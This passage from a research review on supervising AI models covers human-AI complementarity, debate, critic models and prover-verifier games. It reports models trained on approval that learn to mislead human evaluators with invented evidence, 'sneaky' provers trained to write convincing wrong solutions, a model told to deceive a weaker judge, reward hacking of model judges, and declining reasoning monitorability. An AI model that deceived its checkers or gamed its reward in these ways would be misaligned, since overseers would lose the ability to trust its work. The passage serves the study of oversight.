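Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried similar ideas in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, with 416 human raters and 3,957 questions from eight collections. The tasks included spotting unsafe plans by AI agents, detecting deception and checking facts. Majority votes of unaided raters were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3%. The raters and the model made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

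None of the tested methods came close to that. One offered raters up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, with short reasons. Another had Gemini divide each task into parts, fill in the parts it was confident about, and leave the rest to the rater.

| | Unaided | With three candidate answers | With the task in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Claude Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
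| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |

Raters with help corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes but agreed with it more often when it was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. For supervision, the uncorrected mistakes matter more than the added agreement. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% when raters saw candidate answers and to 84.9% when the task was split into parts.

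The researchers did not treat the differences between these groups as proof of cause and effect. On some of the factual questions, the assistants also had no web search, while the comparison models could use it. But the pattern was large and appeared with both kinds of help. Offering alternative answers did not prevent it. In one set of questions about deception, when Claude Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

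Shi and colleagues also tested automatic rules for choosing between the human's answer and the model's, in 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and raters. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using whichever of the two was more accurate. Jain and colleagues probably succeeded because their fact-checker's confidence was lower on sentences it was likely to get wrong. The confidence measures that Shi and colleagues tested were less useful for identifying mistakes.

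Sending only uncertain cases to people also means nobody checks a model's confident mistakes. Based on the published percentages from the fact-checking experiment, the fact-checker was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that were not sent to a person.

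## Training models to write solutions that weaker checkers can judge

The people in those experiments had to work with whatever explanations the model gave them. Developers can also train a model to write explanations that are easier to judge. Ordinary training sometimes makes them harder to judge. Rewarding a model for approval may teach it to persuade, and rewarding it only for right answers does not encourage clear writing.

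### Rewarding approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested the first possibility on two tasks with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote short programs to solve puzzles. Both were open models with about 7 billion parameters, and they compared each model's output before and after reinforcement learning.

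The rewards approximated human approval. For the stories, one reward model imitated people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and another imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to imitate, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its puzzle. They based this rule on a pilot in which people had typically written two or three simple tests for each program.

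They then hired people to judge the results. For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
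|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in false acceptance as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points; in relative terms, false acceptance rose by about 60% in both cases. People approved more of the output even though the models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

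Carelessness doesn't explain the change. People used their full three minutes on the reading answers before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 before). Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory or based on irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more believable.

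The programs changed in a similar way. After training, one wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the benchmark. Before training, the model's attempt at the same puzzle had passed 58.3% of the benchmark tests, and its error was easy to find because the program was divided into clear parts.

### What the reading model could not see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code behind these experiments and finds a serious problem with the reading task. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training software cut each one off after 482. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the questions. The software also left the story out of the reward models' input entirely.

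A model in this position can rarely work out the right answer, and its reward model can't detect whether it has. The model can still increase its reward by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full story, replaced the original model with a newer one that could read longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Training with the Chatbot Arena reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the improvement.

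Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers defended the missing information as part of the design, because real evaluators also lack time to read everything. That is true of many raters. But their paper presented the set-up as ordinary training, and few developers would deliberately train a model on questions it can't answer.

The human results still describe these particular models, since the evaluators did have the stories, but it is unclear how often normal training produces such models. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human test, so they do not know whether people would find the remaining 28% of wrong answers more convincing than before. Higher accuracy doesn't rule that out, since Zhu and colleagues saw accuracy rise and wrong answers become more convincing during preference optimisation.

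The programming result has weaker versions of the same problem. About 30% of the puzzle descriptions were cut short, and a limit of 384 tokens on the model's output may have encouraged dense code. I would be surprised if these limits explained most of the effect, but nobody has rerun the experiment without them.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for matching the known correct answers. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less. But the reward depended only on the answer, and it did not improve the arguments. On the reading task, they were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure.

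### Rewarding only the right answer

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, found that rewarding a model only for correct final answers can make its explanations worse. At OpenAI, they trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, using a program to check the final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

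In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers showed people solutions from different stages of a model's training and gave them 45 seconds to judge each one. The later the stage, the slower and less accurate people were. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on those of a less trained one. The decline was greatest on problems the model often got wrong, where a checker is most needed.

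### A game with three roles

To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues adapted the prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. The same prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. It should write correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role, and in both roles it should write solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

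The researchers split a large set of problems with known answers into two halves, one for each model, and repeated three steps:

1. Train the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. In the first round these come from the untrained prover.
2. Train the prover by reinforcement learning against this verifier, assigning it one of the two roles at random for each problem.
3. Add the new prover's solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training data, and start the next round.

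Both models go back to their original state at the start of each round. Only the verifier's training data changes, so each new verifier learns from the tricks that fooled earlier ones.

The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, using the formula that turns raters' choices into rewards. Here the known answer decides which solution should score higher, so no rater is involved. For the prover, let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of the solutions in its batch. The reward is then

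- V′, if V′ is positive and the answer suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky);
- −V′, if V′ is positive and the answer does not suit the role;
- −1, if V′ is zero or negative.

Under the last rule, an unconvincing solution loses a point regardless of its answer. The researchers also tried a reward that prioritized the role, with a fixed penalty for any answer that didn't suit it, but this worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to find errors.

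In the ideal outcome, the helpful prover always gives right answers that the verifier accepts (completeness), and the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues prove that, when the verifier moves first, the game has a stable outcome if and only if both conditions hold. The proof assumes that a prover can follow any strategy. Real networks can't, and training may never reach such an outcome, so the researchers had to test how close training came to it.

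### One problem in one round

OpenAI illustrates the game with a problem in which Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. The correct answer for the father's age is 45.

Suppose the prover writes the four solutions below. The first three follow samples that OpenAI published, while the fourth and all the scores are invented. The average score is 1. In practice each role has its own batch, but applying both sets of rules to the same solutions makes the rules easier to compare.

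| Solution | Score | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 = 9, and 5 × 9 = 45 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 × 5 = 15, and 5 × 15 = 75 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 × 3 = 9, and 5 × 9 = 36 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Training makes the helpful prover more likely to write the first solution and the sneaky prover more likely to write the second, in which both multiplications are correct but Shawna's age is calculated from the wrong numbers. The sneaky prover gets no reward for the third solution because this verifier already detects false arithmetic.

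In the next round, the verifier's training data includes the second solution, labelled as wrong. The new verifier has to compare the numbers with the wording of the problem to rank this solution below the first. OpenAI's samples follow this order. A sneaky solution from round 1 gives 5 × 9 as 36, and one from round 3 contains the mistake that leads to 75.

The helpful solutions also changed. Before the game, the prover wrote that Shawna is "3² = 9" years old, which gives the right number but doesn't show where it came from. By round 5, it stated Aliya's age and repeated that Shawna is three times as old before multiplying.

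### Why the verifier has to be weak

A verifier that could solve the problem itself could ignore the explanation and compare the prover's answer with its own, so the prover would gain little by writing clearly. A small verifier has to rely on the text, much as a non-expert does. The researchers chose a small verifier partly as a cheap substitute for a human checker.

In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. Results were similar with verifiers that used up to about a sixtieth as much. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

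A verifier can also be too weak. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. One solution to the problem about Shawna was mostly announcements of "useful concepts" and "useful notations" and ended with a sum of 385 dollars. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have made the very small and very large verifiers work. If the limits on verifier size are real, though, a developer would need to choose a new verifier as the prover improves.

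### Whether the verifier and the readers improved

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Because the helpful and sneaky provers were the same model, this could have been a side effect of training one model for two opposing jobs. The researchers therefore trained separate attackers with three different rewards. After the first round, none of them fooled a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. Against weaker verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size, two of the three attacks still worked until round 4. Other attacks might do better, and the researchers say there is no simple way to test them all.

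For the human test, the researchers hired 75 people and left out four whose verdicts were no better than chance. Each person had 45 seconds per solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds progressed.

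By the end, people judged these solutions about as well as those the model had written before any reinforcement learning. The game had made the answers more accurate, but the explanations were no clearer than those of the starting model, which had learned from mathematics written by people.

The scoring also leaves some room for doubt. Evaluators were supposed to judge the whole solution, but the researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. An evaluator who rejected a solution with the right answer because of an invalid step, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, would have been marked wrong.

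Evidence about the sneaky solutions is weaker. People found them harder to judge in later rounds, which suggests that what fools a small model can also fool a person. But this result comes from a pilot with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their verdicts. The sneaky prover may still be useful for producing subtle errors to train models that criticise other models' work.

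### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write clearer solutions. OpenAI reports that training with the prover-verifier game kept about half of the improvement from training for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report final accuracies of about 60% with the game and 80% without it. Together, these figures imply that the model's accuracy was around 40% before training.

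Part of the tax may arise because the prover used the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Someone solving a hard problem may try three methods and abandon two, but a reader wants to see only the one that worked. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested having one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and a second turn the result into a clear solution. They also thought this would be safer, because training pressure on the reasoning text itself might teach a model to hide its intentions.

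Kim and Lee built a small version of this system. They trained a solver to get right answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, read the solver's work and rewrote it for a small verifier. The translator had a sneaky counterpart, which had the right answer and tried to write a convincing argument for a wrong one.

Their system has three conditions:

- The translation must give the same answer as the solver, right or wrong. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, although it says nothing about how the solver reached the answer.
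- The verifier must accept the translation if the answer is right.
- The verifier must reject any argument for a wrong answer.

The original game also required the prover to be right every time. Without that requirement, the conditions can still be met when the solver makes mistakes.

Kim and Lee used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as the solver and translator, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion as the verifier. They tested the models on 1,024 grade-school problems.

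| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. The ordinary game lowered this small model's accuracy by about 35 percentage points, which shows that the tax is not limited to OpenAI's models. Kim and Lee point out that their ordinary prover had no space to reason before writing its solution, which may explain some of that loss.

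A translator that copies the solver's answer will be as accurate as the solver even if its explanation is useless. Kim and Lee did not test whether people can judge the translations better, which would be the more important result. They report that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

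The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems. Unless the verifier rejects every argument for a wrong answer, the translator may learn to defend these mistakes. Kim and Lee tried to discourage this by reversing the reward when the solver was wrong, so that a more convincing translation lost more points. But any translation with a below-average score lost two points, and with four translations per problem, an above-average one could lose at most about 1.7. The reward therefore still favoured translations that were somewhat more convincing than average, even for wrong answers.

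### Small models and people as readers

Both versions of the game used only grade-school mathematics, where every solution rests on facts given in the problem. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied harder material without training any models. They collected 84,396 reasoning texts by 12 open models on competition mathematics, law-school logic puzzles and graduate-level science. They then gave two much smaller models the first part of texts that had led to the right answer, and measured how often the smaller models could finish the problems. A text scores well if a short opening portion is often enough for the smaller models to finish the problem.

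More accurate models tended to write somewhat less helpful texts (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, was right 81% of the time but came eleventh out of 12 for helpfulness. There were large exceptions, such as Kimi K2, which was among the most accurate and came first for helpfulness. The models also differ in many ways besides accuracy, so we can't conclude from this comparison that training for right answers caused the difference in helpfulness.

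Roytburg and colleagues next asked small models to judge whether complete reasoning texts were right. In mathematics, when the texts came from models that had scored well for helpfulness, the small models made fewer false objections and caught more errors. This held for both planted and genuine errors. In the logic puzzles, with planted errors, texts from these models led to fewer false objections but did not help the small models catch more errors.

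In science, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for text length. Their explanation is that a small model can recheck a calculation from the page but can't recover a scientific fact it never learned. A person would have the same difficulty with Ana's contract.

Small models may be a poor substitute for people partly because they respond differently to length. Longer texts tended to help the small models more (a correlation of 0.68), while the users Chen and colleagues interviewed complained that reasoning texts were long and repetitive. A person with 45 seconds may not reach the end of a text that a small model would process in full. If a developer trains a model only to write solutions that help small models, people may not have time to read them.

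*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* tests stronger models on graduate-level science questions. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answer and had it argue for a wrong one to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 over up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 runs, and in 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that its opponent was a smaller model. These rates are low, but Haiku may have been able to answer many of the questions on its own. The researchers also only instructed Sonnet to deceive, and a model trained against Haiku for thousands of steps would probably find better arguments.

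### Reasoning text in the newest models

Ordinary training does little to reward models for staying readable. When Roytburg and colleagues compared only problems that every model had solved, they found almost no relationship between how much a reasoning text helped small models and how highly three open reward models scored it.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what leading developers report about the reasoning text of their newest models. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning text was still legible.

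Monitorability is how well a reader can detect bad behaviour from the reasoning text, so it can fall even if every sentence is clear. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning text. These disclosures therefore don't show how much reinforcement learning has damaged readability. More direct evidence shows that some models' wording has drifted from standard English. When OpenAI published reasoning text from a case where its agents misbehaved, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the originals.

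Davies and Bearman want developers to report a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model calibrated against human ratings would assign the scores. Google DeepMind already reports a measure of this kind. However, the proposed score would use only tasks that the evaluated model solved, and in OpenAI's experiment with grade-school mathematics, legibility suffered most on the problems that the model often got wrong.

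## Using other models to find the flaws

Someone who cannot find the error in an explanation may still be able to judge an objection to it. Suppose a second model reads the advice about Ana's contract and objects that it overlooks the $500 she paid and the rule for options. Ana now has a single claim to check, which she can settle in a few minutes with a guide to contract law.

A critique is a text that points out a suspected flaw. William Saunders and colleagues studied models as critics in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), and in 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the notes that a fact-checking model added to explanations were also short critiques.

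A critic model can invent a flaw, which wastes the checker's time and may lead them to reject a sound answer. It can also miss a real flaw and give the checker nothing to judge, so a critique that finds no flaws is only as reliable as the critic's record of finding errors.

### How often models find real errors

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* provides such a record for physics. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 hard questions in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step. Eight models then read the solutions without knowing the correct answers. They reported whether each solution contained a false step and, if so, which false step came first.

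| Critic | Flawed solutions it objected to | Sound solutions it objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 10% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34% | 26% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash caught almost every flaw because it objected to almost everything. The researchers ran Kimi K3 with little reasoning to save money, so its results may understate what it can do.

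Suppose Fable 5 kept these rates on 1,000 solutions, 100 of them flawed. It would flag 73 flawed solutions and about 35 sound ones, so two in three of its flags would be correct. About 3% of the solutions it passed would be flawed. For the human reader in the earlier example, one in four flags were correct, and 5% of the solutions passed were flawed.

If a person judges only the step that a critic disputes, the critic also has to pick the right step. On average, the eight models named the first false step in only 26% of the flawed solutions. If a critic objects to step 9 when the mistake is in step 4, a careful person may find step 9 sound and approve the flawed solution.

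Some of these misses may be disagreements about where an argument first goes wrong. The researchers set the correct labels by combining the physicists' marks with a separate review by two models. The physicists and the models agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time.

### When the critic knows the answer

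Tests of critics often give them the correct answer, which can make the results misleading. In the same study, researchers scored critics by averaging the share of flawed solutions they objected to and the share of sound ones they passed. The eight models scored 0.64 without the correct answer and 0.80 with it. But comparing each solution's final answer with the correct one, without checking any of the reasoning, would score 0.89.

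Knowing the correct answer raised the detection rate by 30 percentage points on solutions with a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a false step, the rate fell by 8 points, although that sample is too small to establish a decline. In one of them, a model had to say whether a resonance frequency of a violin rises or falls when the player fits a mute. It answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity from frequency. The frequency does fall, because the mute adds mass, so comparing the model's answer with the correct one would not expose the mistake.

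The researchers then told seven of the critics that the wrong answers in 82 solutions were known to be correct. Their rate of objection was 66 percentage points lower than that of critics given the true answer, and 39 points lower than that of critics given no answer. In 177 cases, a critic had earlier found the exact false step on its own, but it accepted the solution in 98 of these when told that the wrong answer was correct. The best critics were also misled, and Fable 5's rate of objection fell from 83% to 19%.

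The researchers also did the reverse with 50 sound solutions, presenting a wrong answer as the correct one. Objections rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new objections, the critic faulted a step in the middle of the solution rather than the conclusion. A person who received such a critique would have to evaluate a specific objection to a sound step.

This can happen without anyone tampering with a test. The researchers closely examined 99 questions and judged 16 of the official answers to be wrong or physically defective.

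### A second model's surprise

Most questions that need supervision have no trusted answer, but a developer can always ask a second model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested an inexpensive way to do this. The second model writes nothing. It reads the first model's answer, and the researchers record how probable it considered each token. If the answer has T tokens and the second model gave them probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

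surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ).

A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has a surprise score of 2, while one with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 has a score of 10. In the researchers' example, Llama 3 confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, but Qwen 2.5, from another developer, assigns that year a low probability.

The researchers measured how often a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one, where guessing gives 0.5. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the second model's surprise averaged 0.73 across 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The best published pair was OLMo checked by Qwen, a model of the same size, where surprise scored 0.90 and OLMo's own uncertainty scored 0.50. The gap in ability between the two models made no clear difference on MMLU, which suggests that a checker with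 different training can help even if it is no stronger.

The signal was weaker on school mathematics, with scores of about 0.65 to 0.70 in the pairs the researchers highlight. On a trivia test, the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes a better signal. All of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and some pairs came from the same family. The method also can't help when both models learned the same falsehood, because the second model will also rate it as likely. It seems most useful for choosing which answers to critique, since a score alone gives a person no reasoning to evaluate.

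### Debate

A critique may be wrong, so it may need a reply, which may need a reply of its own. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed turning this exchange into a game. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers to a question, and each tries to expose mistakes in the other's arguments. A weaker judge, either a person or a model, picks the winner, and training rewards the winning model. The three hoped that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, in which case honesty would be the best strategy.

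*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large software change. The first model writes the change, and the second claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function on that input to show that the value is right. The second disputes one line of the trace, which calls a library of ready-made code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version the live system runs.

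### How little the judge has to read

In a 2024 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the amount of human judgment a debate requires need not grow with the length of the argument. In the simplest version, the first model writes out every step, and the second names one step it considers wrong. However long the argument is, the human judge checks only that step against the earlier ones it relies on. If the step is correct, the first model wins. Otherwise, the second wins.

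An honest second model can win only if it can find a faulty step, so the proof assumes that both models can accurately predict how people would judge each step. It also assumes that people will judge the disputed step correctly. If people share a misconception about that step, debate will favor the model that exploits it.

The paper partly relaxes the second assumption by allowing people to disagree. Its example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first model leaves out a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear methodological flaw in it. If the second model disputes this, a group of raters answers the question, and the first model wins if the share who see such a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

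This version requires that small changes in people's judgments have only a small effect on the conclusion. An average over many answers meets this condition, but a conclusion that depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even does not, because changing one answer reverses it.

The number of human judgments stays fixed as the argument grows, but it can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one dispute would take roughly 20 million judgments, even for a very stable argument. Proofs usually use generous constants, so a practical version could probably use far fewer. The theorem shows how the required work grows, but gives little idea of how much work a debate would take today.

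### Judges who could not see the text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories, which the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each debater defended one of two answers and could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. Each additional round slightly lowered the judge's score.

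For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the sessions with an adviser (p = 0.04). Debates were shorter, and judges saw 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% with an adviser. Advisers who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half the mistakes with an adviser, the judge had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have supplied.

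The mistakes in debates had other causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater had not used an important piece of evidence. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a false claim. Judges were also overconfident when most certain. Answers they considered at least 95% likely to be right were right 88% of the time.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. GPT-4 chose evidence poorly, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right more often when it argued alone for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued alone for the right one (74%).

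In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a clear benefit from model debaters by making them more persuasive. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most convincing. Their 21 human judges, selected from 30 recruits, also judged questions about stories they could not read.

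| Experiment | Debaters or adviser | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In the second experiment, letting the judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy. Their confidence helped predict whether they were right. In debates without questions, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgments, and 94% of those confident judgments were right.

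Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, this time with a model as judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasion helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. But when a single model advised the judge, being more persuasive made the judge less accurate. This matters because training tends to make models more persuasive, whether or not anyone intends it.

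A model that could read the stories answered about 92.5% of similar questions correctly, so a judge who simply accepted its honest answers would probably have done slightly better than one who judged the debates. However, debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume that the model is honest.

### Lacking a text and lacking expertise

The judges in these experiments lacked a document, but they could understand any passage they saw. A quotation from a story can settle a question about that story for any careful reader. But if one debater shows Ana a court decision saying that acceptance takes effect on posting, and the other shows her one saying it takes effect on arrival, she also has to know which decision applies to options in her state.

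The experiments also relied on software that checked every quotation. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a dishonest debater could invent an alternative story, and a judge who had never seen the real one could not tell. Similar checks are possible in some other subjects, using a simulator for mathematics or experimental data for physics, but they would help less with judgments that rest on long experience.

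Debate has a weaker record when the judge and the debaters can see the same material. Carro and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, model judges in this situation did not consistently do better with debate than by answering the question directly.

Two recent experiments tested people on factual claims without hiding a text from them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which many people already had firm views. Accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after a session with a single adviser.

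In 2026, Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each participant judged one debate, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

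Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages fit a debate group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right at first and 53 at the end. Random changes of mind would also have moved a group that started at 41% towards 50%, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. But a separate group, who read debates before a group discussion, also improved, from 52.0% to 63.0%, although that gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

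The discussion itself did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62%. Accuracy was higher when the researchers combined people's independent verdicts, weighting each vote by confidence. These group decisions were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate.

These claims were short, and a person could be wrong about them without following any long reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no expert had checked them. The results are encouraging for correcting mistaken beliefs, but they are weak evidence about checking a 50-step derivation or four pages of medical advice.

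### Models as judges, and training through debate

Human judgment is expensive, so a developer would probably use models to judge most debates in training. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some model judges and harmed others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. The small open model Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Larger models already knew many of the facts, so they had less to learn from debate and more correct beliefs that a persuasive debater could overturn.

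Carro and colleagues also report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That paper cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, though all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

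*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate as a way to train a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge scored solutions on its own, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its real accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable throughout training, and the model reached a higher peak accuracy and kept it for many more steps.

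The critic can also learn to exploit the judge by raising objections that sound convincing whether or not the solution contains an error. The researchers warn that this tends to happen unless the training limits what each player can do. In a debate, rewarding the critic for every rejected solution would recreate the problem of rewarding a model for approval, because the critic could earn rewards with convincing but false accusations.

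### An error that neither debater can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that an honest debater often can't find the flaw in an argument, even when both debaters know there is one. They had been running debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution.

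Suppose a false claim depends on 100 plausible subclaims all being true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only say that each subclaim has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the judge picks one to examine, it will be true 99 times out of 100. Finding the error with 95% probability would require checking 95 of the 100, which is the work debate was supposed to avoid.

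The judge also can't reject every argument of this kind. An honest debater may defend a true claim with 100 true subclaims, and a dishonest opponent can insist that one of them must be wrong. The judge hears the same two speeches whether the argument is honest or dishonest. The only difference is that the honest argument always passes spot checks, while the dishonest one almost always does.

For example, a quick test can show that a large number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can deny this by picking some value X and claiming that the number has no prime factors below X and none above it. One of those claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also find the factors, and nobody knows how to do that for large enough numbers. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain why failing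 to find a factor proves so little. In their physics debates, however, they saw no comparable way to tell dishonest arguments from honest ones.

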